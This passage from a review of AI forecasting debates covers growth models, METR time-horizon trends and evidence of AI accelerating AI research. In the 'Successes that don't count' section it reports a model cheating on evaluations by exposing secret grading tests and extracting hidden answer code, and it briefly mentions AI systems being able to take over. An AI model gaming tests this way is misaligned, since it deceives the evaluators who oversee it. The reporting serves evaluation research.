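Narayanan named specific developments that would change his mind. He would count it as evidence against the speed limit if developers produced a real-world skill mostly in the laboratory, such as driving a car, planning a wedding, or drafting an effective legal complaint after talking to the client. An agent reliable enough to do someone's shopping would be "super convincing" even if it was too slow and expensive to sell. A general assistant that could send emails and book flights out of the box in 2025 or 2026 would be a big shift. So would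 evidence from inside AI companies that staff were rapidly deferring to AI across broad areas, with systems working at the level of team leaders, handling procurement and moving large sums of money.

Cotra's fear depends on AI skills transferring well from simulations and internal use. Evidence that each job needs enormous amounts of its own data would weaken that fear, though Cotra did not name one decisive result. If jobs did need that much data, Cotra said, harms would appear first in smaller forms, and people would have many chances to respond.

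Some of the evidence Narayanan asked for has since appeared. The share of Anthropic's research that Claude leads has risen steeply. This is a rapid handover inside an AI company, but only in research and not yet across procurement, sales and finance. None of the models Hong tried on everyday tasks met the standard of an employee. Narayanan's conditions therefore look partly met where Cotra expected change first, but unmet in ordinary work.

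### What the authors have changed since 2025

They have kept the four stages and still expect the process to take decades, but their treatment of self-improving AI has changed. The original essay said their argument applied even if progress in methods sped up without limit. The September 2025 guide kept that claim, but added in a footnote that they were more likely to be wrong if AI achieved recursive self-improvement. By July 2026, Narayanan had moved this exception into the main argument. The exception is substantial because the other side predicts exactly that. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project's reply to the original essay, argues that recursive self-improvement will begin within 2 to 10 years and produce models able to overcome the supposed limits.

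Narayanan answers that trials, data and institutions would remain as slow as before. He also doubts that AI can do the creative part of research. For *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), his group gave agents the central questions of two unpublished machine-learning papers and had the papers' authors grade the results. The group concluded that agents can't yet do open-ended research. Grading by people who have thought about a question for months is a good design, but two papers are a small sample, and the study came out before the models of November 2026.

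The 2026 essays also make clearer that the forecast does not cover misuse. *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (Thompson, 2026) accepted that AI's effects on jobs would be slow but argued that cyberattacks and biological weapons might call for extraordinary government action. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that they had never relied on slow adoption to contain such risks, since an attacker can use AI without first reforming an organisation. They rely on defenders keeping up, and would rather governments invest in resilience than try to restrict access to capable models.

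Narayanan and Kapoor have also said what would count against their view. In November 2025, Asterisk published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint statement by the two of them and three *AI 2027* authors. It defines "strong AGI" as AI that can learn, adapt and work independently at least as well as top humans, and can do virtually everything they do faster and more cheaply. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed that if companies develop and deploy such a system within a decade, their view will have failed or stopped being useful. They expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years. At the time, both sides thought that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029, and that the world early that year would look much as it did in 2025. A year later, the AI Futures Project had moved its forecast dates much earlier, while Narayanan and Kapoor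 had not changed theirs.

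## The case for an economic transformation that arrives later

Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu expect AI to change the economy far more than Narayanan and Kapoor do, but later than the AI Futures Project does. They worked on forecasts at Epoch AI and then co-founded Mechanize, a startup that aims to automate all work, which gives them a commercial interest in the subject. Erdil has since joined Google DeepMind. They think AI that can do nearly any job could make the world economy grow about ten times as fast as it does now, but that building it will take a long time because it depends on progress in much more than AI research.

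Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) set out the argument about growth in *Explosive growth from AI automation*. They define *explosive growth* as a year in which world output exceeds its previous peak by more than 30%, a rate at which output doubles in a little over two and a half years. A rebound from a disaster does not count, because growth is measured from the previous peak.

### Labour that can be built

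Economists often describe an economy with a production function, an equation that turns inputs into output. The simplest one in the review is:

Y = A × L^0.7 × K^0.3

Y is output, L is labour and K is capital, such as buildings and machines. A is total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output that the amounts of labour and capital don't explain, and it roughly represents technology. Doubling both labour and capital doubles output, but doubling capital alone raises it by only 23%, since 2^0.3 is about 1.23.

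Labour matters more than capital in this equation, but an economy can't simply buy more of it, because the number of workers in the world depends mostly on births. A firm can spend its profits on more machines, but each new machine adds less output if the number of workers stays the same.

AI that can replace a worker would remove this limit. Firms could spend part of their output on chips and electricity to run AI workers, then use part of what those workers produce to run more of them. Suppose an economy starts with 100 units of labour and 100 of capital, and A equals 1, so it produces 100 units a year. It saves 20% of its output, one unit of output buys one unit of either input, and nothing wears out. All the savings go into capital if labour is fixed, but they are split equally between capital and labour if firms can build labour.

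| Year | Output if labour is fixed | Output if labour can be built |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 106 | 110 |
| 10 | 145 | 259 |
| 20 | 176 | 673 |

In this example, growth falls from 5.6% in the first year to 1.6% in the twentieth if labour is fixed, but stays at 10% if firms can build AI workers. These workers never get smarter and technology never improves, so the argument does not depend on a software feedback loop.

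A larger economy can also pay for more research, which improves technology (A) and adds to the effect, although new ideas get harder to find. Using an estimate of how quickly this happens in the United States, Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that growth would keep accelerating as long as doubling labour and capital together raised output by more than about 60%. In the equation above, doubling both raises output by 100%, so growth could keep accelerating even if inputs that nobody can multiply, such as land, lowered that figure somewhat.

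### What an AI worker costs

The 10% in the example comes from made-up prices. To get a realistic rate, Erdil and Besiroglu needed the cost of an AI worker. They took an estimate that the human brain performs about 10^15 operations per second, combined it with the chip prices of the time, and arrived at about $15,000. If *s* is the share of output that the economy saves and *c* is the cost of an AI worker in dollars, their model gives:

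annual growth ≈ 1,262 × *s* ÷ *c*^0.7

With savings of 20% and a cost of $15,000, the economy grows 30% a year, just enough to count as explosive. If the brain does ten times as much computation, which some estimates allow, an AI worker costs $150,000 and growth is only 6%. Erdil and Besiroglu expected falling hardware prices to make up for much of this, because the price of a given amount of computation was halving about every two and a half years. The formula also leaves out wear. If machines lose 30% of their value each year, the economy has to save 40% of its output, as some East Asian economies have done, to grow 30% a year.

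A bigger weakness is how little equipment the AI workers get. In the fastest-growing version of the model, 70% of investment goes into AI workers and 30% into everything else, so each AI worker has about $6,400 of other capital to work with. By the review's own figures, American capital is roughly $390,000 per worker. If each AI worker needed that much too, the same equation would give growth of about 5.5% a year, which is very fast for a rich country but far from explosive. The $390,000 figure is too high for much office work, since software doesn't need a desk, but $6,400 is surely too low for factories and building sites. The calculation also leaves out robots, which cost around $100,000 each for a task like welding.

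Besiroglu gave a quicker version of the argument in a 2025 interview with Patel. An H100, a leading AI chip at the time, cost about $30,000 and did roughly as much computation as a brain. If it ran software as good as a brain's, it could earn a human wage of $50,000 to $100,000 a year and pay for a second chip in well under a year. The number of AI workers could then double about once a year. This assumes their owners reinvest the earnings and wages hold up as AI workers multiply. In the production function, wages fall if labour grows faster than capital.

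### The odds they gave in 2023

Erdil and Besiroglu examined nine objections and judged how likely each was to prevent explosive growth. They gave five of them a 10–33% chance: regulation, inputs that nobody can expand quickly, slow automation, difficulty in making AI do what people want, and official statistics that miss the growth. They gave the other four a 1–10% chance: research that turns out to be too hard, people's preference for goods and services from other people, the failure of earlier technologies to speed up growth, and physical limits.

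If each of the first five objections has a 20% chance of holding, each of the other four has a 5% chance, and all nine are independent, the chance that at least one holds is about 73%. Erdil and Besiroglu argue that the objections are not independent. For example, if intelligence turns out to be very useful for getting around obstacles in general, several objections fail together.

At the time, they concluded that if AI could do nearly all the work people do, explosive growth this century was "about as likely as not", which they defined as a probability of 33–66%. They considered anything under 20% unreasonably low. They also warned against high confidence, because the models had to describe an economy unlike any economists had observed.

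They regarded regulation as among the more serious objections. Governments could restrict large training runs or keep AI out of hospitals and courts, but any government that didn't join in would stand to gain enormously. From the 1780s to the 1840s, England banned the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers to keep its industrial methods at home. Smugglers got both out, along with blueprints, and the government eventually gave up the bans. In the 2025 interview, Erdil still thought regulation was the strongest objection, and said it was not unreasonable to put the chance of effective worldwide restrictions at 10–20%.

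### Why they expect a delay

None of this establishes when AI will be able to replace most workers. In the interview with Patel, Erdil estimated that AI will be able to do everything a remote worker does around 2045. Besiroglu's estimate was perhaps five years earlier.

Besiroglu and Erdil both think that the idea of an intelligence explosion puts too much weight on one input. Besiroglu compared it to calling the Industrial Revolution a "horsepower explosion". Engines provided far more power, but farming, transport, law, finance and cities all changed in the same period, and each change made the others more useful. Erdil's example was the light bulb. The basic idea of heating something until it glows was simple, but Edison had to test many filaments to find one that was durable and efficient, and then build power stations and lines, because American homes had no electricity. A brilliant reasoner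 might have found the filament sooner, but people would still have had to build the power stations and lines.

They apply the same reasoning to AI. Besiroglu counted three big advances over the previous decade or so: playing complex games, using language, and abstract reasoning. That is about one every three years, or one for each thousandfold increase in training compute. AI might still need several more, such as staying coherent over very long tasks, acting independently, and combining sight, sound and text as people do. But he thought training compute could grow only another 1,000- to 10,000-fold before data centres, power plants and chip factories took up a sizeable share of world output. At the old rate, that is enough for one more advance. This forecast is rough, because it rests on only three cases and nobody has a rule for what counts as one advance.

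Missing data is another reason for delay. Like Narayanan and Kapoor, Erdil thinks that written text leaves out many of the skills people use at work, and that using AI across the economy will probably be the most efficient way to collect the missing data. If so, AI has to spread before it can become fully capable, whereas the AI Futures Project thinks it can become superhuman inside one company before it spreads.

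Erdil and Besiroglu also doubt that reasoning is the hard part of intelligence. They rely on *Moravec's paradox*, the observation that machines often master what people find difficult, such as chess, long before they master what people find easy. Besiroglu attributes this to evolution, which has had hundreds of millions of years to refine movement and perception but very little time to refine mathematical ability. Success in mathematics is therefore weaker evidence of general ability in an AI than in a person. Erdil gave the example of an Anthropic model that got stuck for 48 hours in Mount Moon, a cave in the video game *Pokémon Red*, though it could probably have told a player how to get through.

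Patel replied that developers had turned a raw language model into a useful chatbot with about 1% more computation and seemed to have added reasoning with similarly little, so independent action might not take much more either. Besiroglu answered that reasoning looked easy only in hindsight. A team that tried to build a reasoning model in 2015 would have lacked the chips, the data and years of engineering. His point about the past is fair, but it doesn't show how much of the groundwork for independent action was already in place by 2025.

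Some of their evidence is weaker now. Erdil said in 2025 that he had never seen a reasoning model produce a mathematical concept that was even slightly interesting to a mathematician. AI has since helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which is much more than he seemed to expect from systems he described as knowledgeable but not creative. But his remark was about new concepts, and there is still little evidence that AI can produce interesting ones.

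Erdil expects firms to adopt AI much faster than Narayanan and Kapoor do once it can fully replace a worker. Firms already know how to take on new staff, he said, and even in a difficult job a new worker may need only six months to become productive. Present systems spread slowly because firms must reorganise around their weaknesses, and an AI that could do the whole job would require much less reorganisation. Erdil therefore expects most of the delay to come before AI can do the work, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect a long delay afterwards as well.

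### A separate robot economy

Patel also asked whether AI could bypass the wider economy by building a city of robot factories in the desert, which would then build more robot factories. Erdil found this much more plausible than a software feedback loop on its own, because the hardware and data would grow along with the software. But he thought one city would probably be too small. The chip industry draws on materials and suppliers from all over the world, and copying that supply chain would cost far more than trading with it.

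Kokotajlo had suggested to Patel that this may not matter much for human control. He wants to know when AI will have more physical power than people, however it gets it. Patel mentioned the Spanish conquerors of the Americas, who took over even though they relied on local labour. Erdil agreed that AI systems would eventually be powerful enough to take over if they all decided to, but he said we can't infer from this what they would do. He pointed out that the United States could easily invade Guatemala but doesn't. The example is only mildly reassuring, since it depends on the stronger side having little to gain.

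### Erdil and Kokotajlo in November 2026

On Patel's podcast on November 27, 2026, Erdil put the chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029 at around 20%, while Kokotajlo put it above 50%. They disagreed mainly about the software feedback loop. Erdil doubted that better AI could keep getting enough extra out of a fixed stock of chips and a roughly fixed stock of real-world data to make, for example, ten years of progress in six months. He did not rule this out, but said the evidence was too weak for high confidence.

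Erdil's median date for full automation is now 2040, five years earlier than the date he gave in 2025 for remote work alone, which should be easier to automate. He had once expected an even longer wait. According to the *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*, he told Matthew Barnett, then his colleague, in Epoch AI's *Disagreements on AGI Timelines* that he expected AI to take 30 to 35 years or more to drive substantial economic growth. Barnett expected 10 to 15.

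Erdil predicts that in 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game on the online store Steam, and robots will be able to do simple jobs such as folding laundry at about human speed. In 2025, Besiroglu said that an AI finishing an unfamiliar new Steam game would be a substantial reason to change his mind about how soon AI would match people. Erdil now expects AI to pass that test within about a year, but still thinks full automation is more than a decade away.

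Kokotajlo accepts that current AI systems have serious weaknesses, including needing a lot of data to learn. He expects these to "melt away relatively quickly" once AI has taken over AI research, leaving systems that can learn fast from any kind of experience. So he thinks AI would not need years of practice in each kind of work. This is the strongest reply to Erdil, but it assumes that laboratory research can solve the problem, which Erdil doubts.

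Kokotajlo also argued in an earlier interview, which Rodriguez and Cox summarised, that people who say deep learning is about to hit a wall have a terrible record. That counts against anyone who expects progress to stop, but less against Erdil, who expects it to continue while needing more chips and more data from real work.

Patel reported that the two agreed on more than he had expected. Neither thought the gap between their probabilities was huge, and both thought even the lower figure was high enough to require a workable plan for the world. They also agreed that the United States should stop antagonising China if a safe outcome is likely to require a global treaty.

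## How fast capability is growing, and what the measurements show

Kokotajlo, Erdil and Narayanan all expect AI to keep getting more capable, but their forecasts depend on different amounts of growth. The AI Futures Project's dates assume that the fast gains of the past two years will continue. Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast would hold even if progress were much slower, and they think it would also hold if progress were much faster. METR's time horizon is the measure that people on every side cite most often.

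### From timed experts to a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced the measure because nobody could say what a rising benchmark score meant in practice. They expressed difficulty in a unit that everyone understands, the time a person needs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

1. METR collects self-contained tasks with clear success criteria, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.
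2. It pays experts to do the tasks as quickly as they can. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so times of one, two and four hours give two hours.
3. It gives an AI agent the same tasks, six times each, with limits on time and on how much text the agent may produce. Reviewers then check suspicious successes for cheating.
4. It fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the task's length.
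5. It reads off the lengths at which the curve crosses 50% and 80%.

The curve has the form

p = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the task's length, h is the 50% time horizon (the task length at which p is 50%), and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes in August 2025, according to a forum post that quotes METR's figures (tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*). Those two points make β about 0.8. The same curve gives GPT-5 a 27% chance on an eight-hour task, and a 99% chance only on tasks of about half a minute. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could change the result.

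A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about two hours. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The even odds of success at that length are an average across tasks, not the odds on each one. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Some of its failures were therefore consistent, and others were of the erratic kind that worries Narayanan.

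### The trend up to late 2026

In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228, and the number that take a person at least eight hours from 14 to 31. Since 2019, the best models' horizon had doubled about every 196 days. The original tasks gave almost the same figure, with an interval of 162 to 223 days. Since 2023 the doubling time had been 131 days, with an interval of 107 to 161, and since 2024 it had been 89 days. In a year, the horizon grows 3.6 times at the slowest of these rates, 6.9 times at the middle one and 17 times at the fastest.

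| Model | Date | 50% horizon | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5–1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2–3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2–8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | 5.3–66 hours |
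| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | March 2026 | At least 16 hours | 8.5–55 hours |

METR estimated the first five horizons in January 2026 with the new tasks, which is why GPT-5's is longer here than its 2025 estimate. The new tasks lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%. The change of tasks alone cut the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. In March METR also corrected a statistical mistake, which Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* says reduced the estimate for Opus 4.6 from about 14.5 hours to 12.

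METR warns that its January tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so Mythos Preview was at the limit of what they can measure. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported results from a new set with much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon has been doubling every 3.6 months.

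That growth rate, about ten times a year, matches the one in an earlier forum analysis, *METR time horizons now 10x year*, which predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027. Companies had recently begun to spend much more on reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and learns from those that score well. This spending could rise very fast only while it was a small part of the total. By November 2026, METR's figures did not show the predicted slowdown.

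### What the trend gives if it continues

Suppose the horizon was 16 hours in mid-March 2026. A working month is about 167 hours, or 10.4 times as long, which would take 3.4 doublings. At 131 days per doubling, the horizon would reach a working month after 443 days, in June 2027. A working year of 2,000 hours is 125 times as long as 16 hours and would take almost exactly seven doublings.

| Doubling time | Horizon reaches a working month | Horizon reaches a working year |
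|---|---|---|
| 196 days (since 2019) | January 2028 | December 2029 |
| 131 days (since 2023) | June 2027 | September 2028 |
| 89 days (since 2024) | January 2027 | November 2027 |

The projection also depends on Mythos Preview's true horizon, which is uncertain. If the horizon doubles every 131 days, it reaches a month in October 2026 from a starting point of 55 hours, but not until late September 2027 from 8.5 hours. Starting from 16 hours, it reaches a 40-hour week in early September 2026 if it doubles every 131 days, and at the end of November if it doubles every 196 days. As a rough check, the measured horizon of about a week by November 20 easily fits the 131-day rate and doesn't rule out the 196-day rate, especially since the newer measurement used different tasks.

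These dates are for a 50% success rate. GPT-5's 50% horizon was about 5.5 times its 80% horizon, a gap of nearly two and a half doublings. If that ratio holds, AI will not succeed on 80% of month-long tasks until about April 2028 at the 131-day rate, or May 2029 at the 196-day rate. METR finds that the 50% and 80% trends have been very similar, which supports assuming the ratio will hold, although evidence from inside OpenAI counts against it.

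### How good are the human times?

Human experts timed only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in the January set, and METR used estimates for the rest. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) gives this and the small number of very long tasks as reasons not to take the 12-hour figure for Opus 4.6 literally. When a model can do nearly every task in a test, a few results determine whether its estimated horizon is 10 hours or 50.

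Errors in the human times affect individual horizons much more than they affect the doubling time. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, repeated METR's calculation while allowing for uncertainty in those times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a consistent error as large as the typical difference between two experts would make every horizon too long or too short by a factor of 2.3. With horizons doubling every 131 days, that would shift any forecast date by about five months. Counting people's failed attempts as well as their successes raises the horizons by 28–47%. METR thinks its human times are probably too long, because the people it hires don't know the project and so work more like a new employee than like someone who has been in the job for years.

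ErnestScribbler could not test for one possible bias in the doubling time. If METR gave the harder tasks to stronger experts, those tasks would look shorter than they are, and AI's progress on them would look slower.

The time a task takes humans is also an uneven guide to how hard it is for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted results for 26 AIs on the 228 tasks without assuming that each doubling in human time makes a task harder by the same amount. Tasks that take humans 30 minutes were hardly any harder for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. Extending the length of task an AI can do from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

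This could explain part of the acceleration, since the best models passed through the easy stretch between 2023 and early 2025, but it can't explain all of it. Claude Sonnet 3.7 was already past that stretch in February 2025, with a horizon of one hour, and Mythos Preview reached 16 hours about 13 months later. That is four doublings, or one every 96 days. Even at the bottom of Mythos Preview's interval, 8.5 hours, the horizon doubled every 124 days.

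### Successes that don't count

METR counts a model as cheating when it raises its score by exploiting a fault in the test or using a method the task forbids. In its June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with its standard agent set-up. In one task, the model's trial submissions contained hidden code that revealed the secret tests METR would use to grade it. In another, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The model's measured horizon depended heavily on how METR treated such attempts.

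Finding a hole in a test takes some skill, but it doesn't help an employer who needs working software. Counting a detected cheat as a failure could also underestimate the model, which might have solved the task honestly if the shortcut had been closed. METR says its prompts may also affect how often models cheat. As models get better at cheating, their scores will depend more on which cheats reviewers notice.

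### The same agents on real assignments

METR chooses tasks that a computer can grade and that need no background knowledge of a project, but most jobs involve other people, unwritten context and results that are hard to score. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude, although it found similar exponential trends in other fields. It also found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that they scored substantially lower when people judged the whole result than when automatic tests graded it.

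OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) checks progress on ordinary work by looking at how coding agents handle tasks from OpenAI's own researchers. According to the estimates reported in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the share of tasks that agents finished without human help rose between March and October 2026, from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Success also varied widely by type of work, with agents succeeding 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users.

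A curve like METR's, drawn through the middle of those two bands, gives a rough time horizon for OpenAI's internal work. At 50% success, the horizon rises from about 50 minutes in March to 2 hours 15 minutes in October, doubling every five months. That falls between METR's doubling times of 131 and 196 days, so the pace looks similar. But the horizon itself is far shorter, a small fraction of the working week that METR's tests suggest. At 80% success, it rises only from about 13 minutes to 16. The curve is based on only two bands, and the 80% figures lie well outside them, but they suggest that reliability on real tasks has improved much less than the 50% trend implies.

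The writer Ramez Naam makes a stronger version of this case in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), which compares horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with internal data from OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons for matched models are 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best model available on September 1, the extrapolation gives 26.7 hours, while the companies' data imply about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google.

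Those ratios are less certain than they look. Naam converts scores on a capability index into horizons well beyond the range METR had measured, and any error in the conversion carries over to the ratios. Critics also told Naam that some real assignments may be impossible. If more than a fifth fail because the agent lacks access to a system or the request makes no sense, no agent can reach 80%. Naam's broader point holds up without the extrapolation, since OpenAI also found that its models did worse on its employees' tasks than on METR's original ones. Anyone who takes a one-week horizon to mean that AI can do a week of ordinary office work without help is greatly overestimating present AI.

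### Has growth passed its turning point?

Any real-world exponential trend must end eventually. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026), Ge, Bastani and Bastani argued that an S-shaped curve fits METR's data at least as well as an exponential one. An S-shaped curve looks exponential at first, is steepest at its turning point, and then levels off. When they fitted such a curve to 15 leading models released up to November 2025, the estimated turning point was June 6, 2025.

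The S-curve had a mean squared error of 27, against 340 for METR's exponential. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair. Their curve has more adjustable parameters, they tested it on the same data they had fitted it to, and they measured errors in raw time, while METR fits the logarithm of time. In raw time, the newest models dominate the total error. Missing GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 173 minutes by 10% counts about ten times as much as missing GPT-4's 5.4 minutes by a factor of two. A logarithmic fit gives every doubling equal weight, from seconds to hours.

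Results from later models can be used to test the claim, because a curve of this kind is at exactly half its ceiling when it reaches its turning point. On METR's original tasks, o3 had a horizon of 94 minutes in April 2025 and Grok 4 had one of 109 minutes in July. The horizon at the turning point in early June was therefore about 100 minutes, and the ceiling should be about 3 hours 20 minutes. Opus 4.5 scored 4 hours 49 minutes on the same tasks, a result METR had published before the paper came out, though its interval was wide enough to include the ceiling. Mythos Preview is stronger evidence against the claim, because even the bottom of its interval is 8.5 hours, while the ceiling on METR's newer tasks is roughly five and a half hours.

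Ge and colleagues also built a second model, which treats capability as the product of two S-curves, one for the base model and one for the ability to reason at length before answering, which companies began to train explicitly in 2024. The base curve passed its inflection point, where growth starts to slow, in November 2024, and they expected the reasoning curve to reach its own on June 6, 2026. The model stays close to METR's exponential until July 2026, when the exponential puts the length of tasks AI can complete at a little under six hours. After that, capability can at most roughly double, because the base curve is nearly flat and the reasoning curve is at half its ceiling. That would bring the task length to perhaps 12 hours, well short of a week's work.

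Both fitted curves have therefore failed, but the argument behind the second has not. Ge and colleagues prove that several S-curves multiplied together, each starting as the previous one flattens, can look like steady exponential growth until the final one flattens. On this view, the trend continues only as long as researchers keep finding new methods as productive as reasoning was. Besiroglu's count of one big advance every three years rests on a similar idea.

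METR responds to proposals for an S-curve by saying that it has seen no slowing, and that nobody can estimate the ceiling without any. The early part of an S-curve is nearly identical to an exponential, so tiny changes in the data can move the predicted ceiling enormously. This is a good reason to distrust any particular date for a plateau, but it is not evidence that a plateau is far away, because the data would look the same shortly before one.

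The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* raises a more basic problem, which is that calling growth exponential assumes a scale with equal steps, like the degrees on a thermometer, and no measure of AI capability has such a scale. The time a task takes a human is a convenient unit, but an AI that can complete tasks twice as long is not twice as capable in any general sense.

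### Other measures

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) puts models that never took the same tests on one scale. It jointly estimates each benchmark's difficulty and each model's capability, so that a model is expected to score about 50% on a benchmark whose difficulty matches its capability. The index has risen faster since 2024, and Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds acceleration on three metrics.

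Epoch AI finds no acceleration on a fourth metric, WeirdML V2, which tests whether models can solve unusual machine-learning problems without external tools. Companies have not concentrated their recent reinforcement learning on such problems. Epoch AI cautions that it has only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a change. The three metrics that show acceleration mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and companies have trained hardest. They therefore confirm the acceleration METR found, but share the bias of METR's measure towards work that is easy to check.

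FrontierMath is Epoch AI's collection of difficult, unpublished mathematics problems with answers that a computer can verify. When it appeared in November 2024, models solved fewer than 2% of the problems. By September 2026 the best models had reached 94%, according to Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped* (2026). With so few problems left unsolved, the test can't measure much more progress, and attention has moved to problems that no person had solved.

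Besides the Navier–Stokes problem and the Riemann hypothesis, these include the local smoothing conjecture, a question from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. According to OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026), its models found a proof on October 18, and a version that the proof checker Lean could verify was ready the next day. The proof also settles two other central conjectures of analysis in every dimension.

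METR can't assign a time horizon to a result like this, because it would need a human completion time and experts had failed to prove the conjecture for 35 years. The proofs are strong evidence that AI's best work now exceeds what the leading specialists had managed, and they can't be a product of memorised answers or badly written tests. They are weaker evidence of how often AI succeeds, because an announcement of solved problems, unlike a time horizon, doesn't count the problems the system tried and failed to solve.

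Another project shows that AI can complete very large jobs when it can check each step. In *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), the company Axiom Math describes how dozens of agents took 24 days to produce a computer-checked version of the proof classifying the finite simple groups, which takes up about 15,000 pages in its human form. Staff directed the agents, and much of the work could be divided among them. METR would not count the project as one enormously long task, because it defines a task as something that people can't easily split into independent pieces.

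### Work that a computer can't grade

METR has begun to test judgement directly. Its September 2026 evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 used five tasks (METR, 2026). One was a version of a popular contest to train a small language model quickly on a limited budget, and another used a collection of conceptual arguments that people had rated. The November update added similar work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR also asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful.

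Models have still improved at this. METR now rates newer ones such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on test design, up from "clearly below the bar" a year ago. Kapoor welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised that models fell short on them. Matt Putz, a co-author of the update, expects trends on tasks like these to remain hard to establish. Experts have to grade each attempt by hand, and a change from one verbal rating to another over a year isn't enough to calculate a doubling time.

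This leaves a gap in the evidence for forecasts that depend on judgement, such as the AI Futures Project's forecast based on research taste. The long, well-measured trends come from tasks whose answers a computer can check. The horizon dates are a reasonable guide to when AI could do research without people if skill at those tasks carries over to judgement. If it carries over only partly, AI could pass a time horizon of one working month on METR's chart while researchers still had to decide what it should work on.

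## Whether AI is already speeding up AI research

An AI that can finish a week of checkable work does not necessarily make a laboratory faster. The time researchers save may go to checking its output, waiting for chips, or doing work they would once have skipped. Until the autumn of 2026, most public evidence on this question came from the AI companies. METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on November 5, is the most detailed attempt by outsiders to measure the effect from inside a leading company.

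### What METR saw

METR's team carried out the assessment between August 12 and October 29, with a combined effort of roughly 2.5 full-time staff. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team held about 15 interviews with staff and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR passage that also lists Anthropic's own analyses of how much AI speeds up its work, and its forecasts for a future model, among the material reviewed.

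METR is funded by donations and took no payment for the work, Chan and Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Anthropic gave it free use of its models, though, mostly for analysing the data. METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models, according to Lorica (2026) in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*.

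Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the published report. It redacted most of the key evidence and told METR that this was to protect confidential information that could speed up other developers. That reason is believable, since rivals would gain a lot from knowing which methods work, but the redactions prevent outsiders from checking the strongest part of the case. METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that even with full access, both its own staff and Anthropic's researchers were very unsure how to interpret it.

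### Twice the earlier pace

The main public measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, and covers public models as well as ones Anthropic had not released. METR estimated that Anthropic's scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as they had from March 2024 to October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

The interval covers only the uncertainty within METR's preferred analysis. Other analyses of the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers lowered the figure to 1.4. METR offers two explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make some of its apparent acceleration an error. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, so comparing them on those benchmarks could be misleading.

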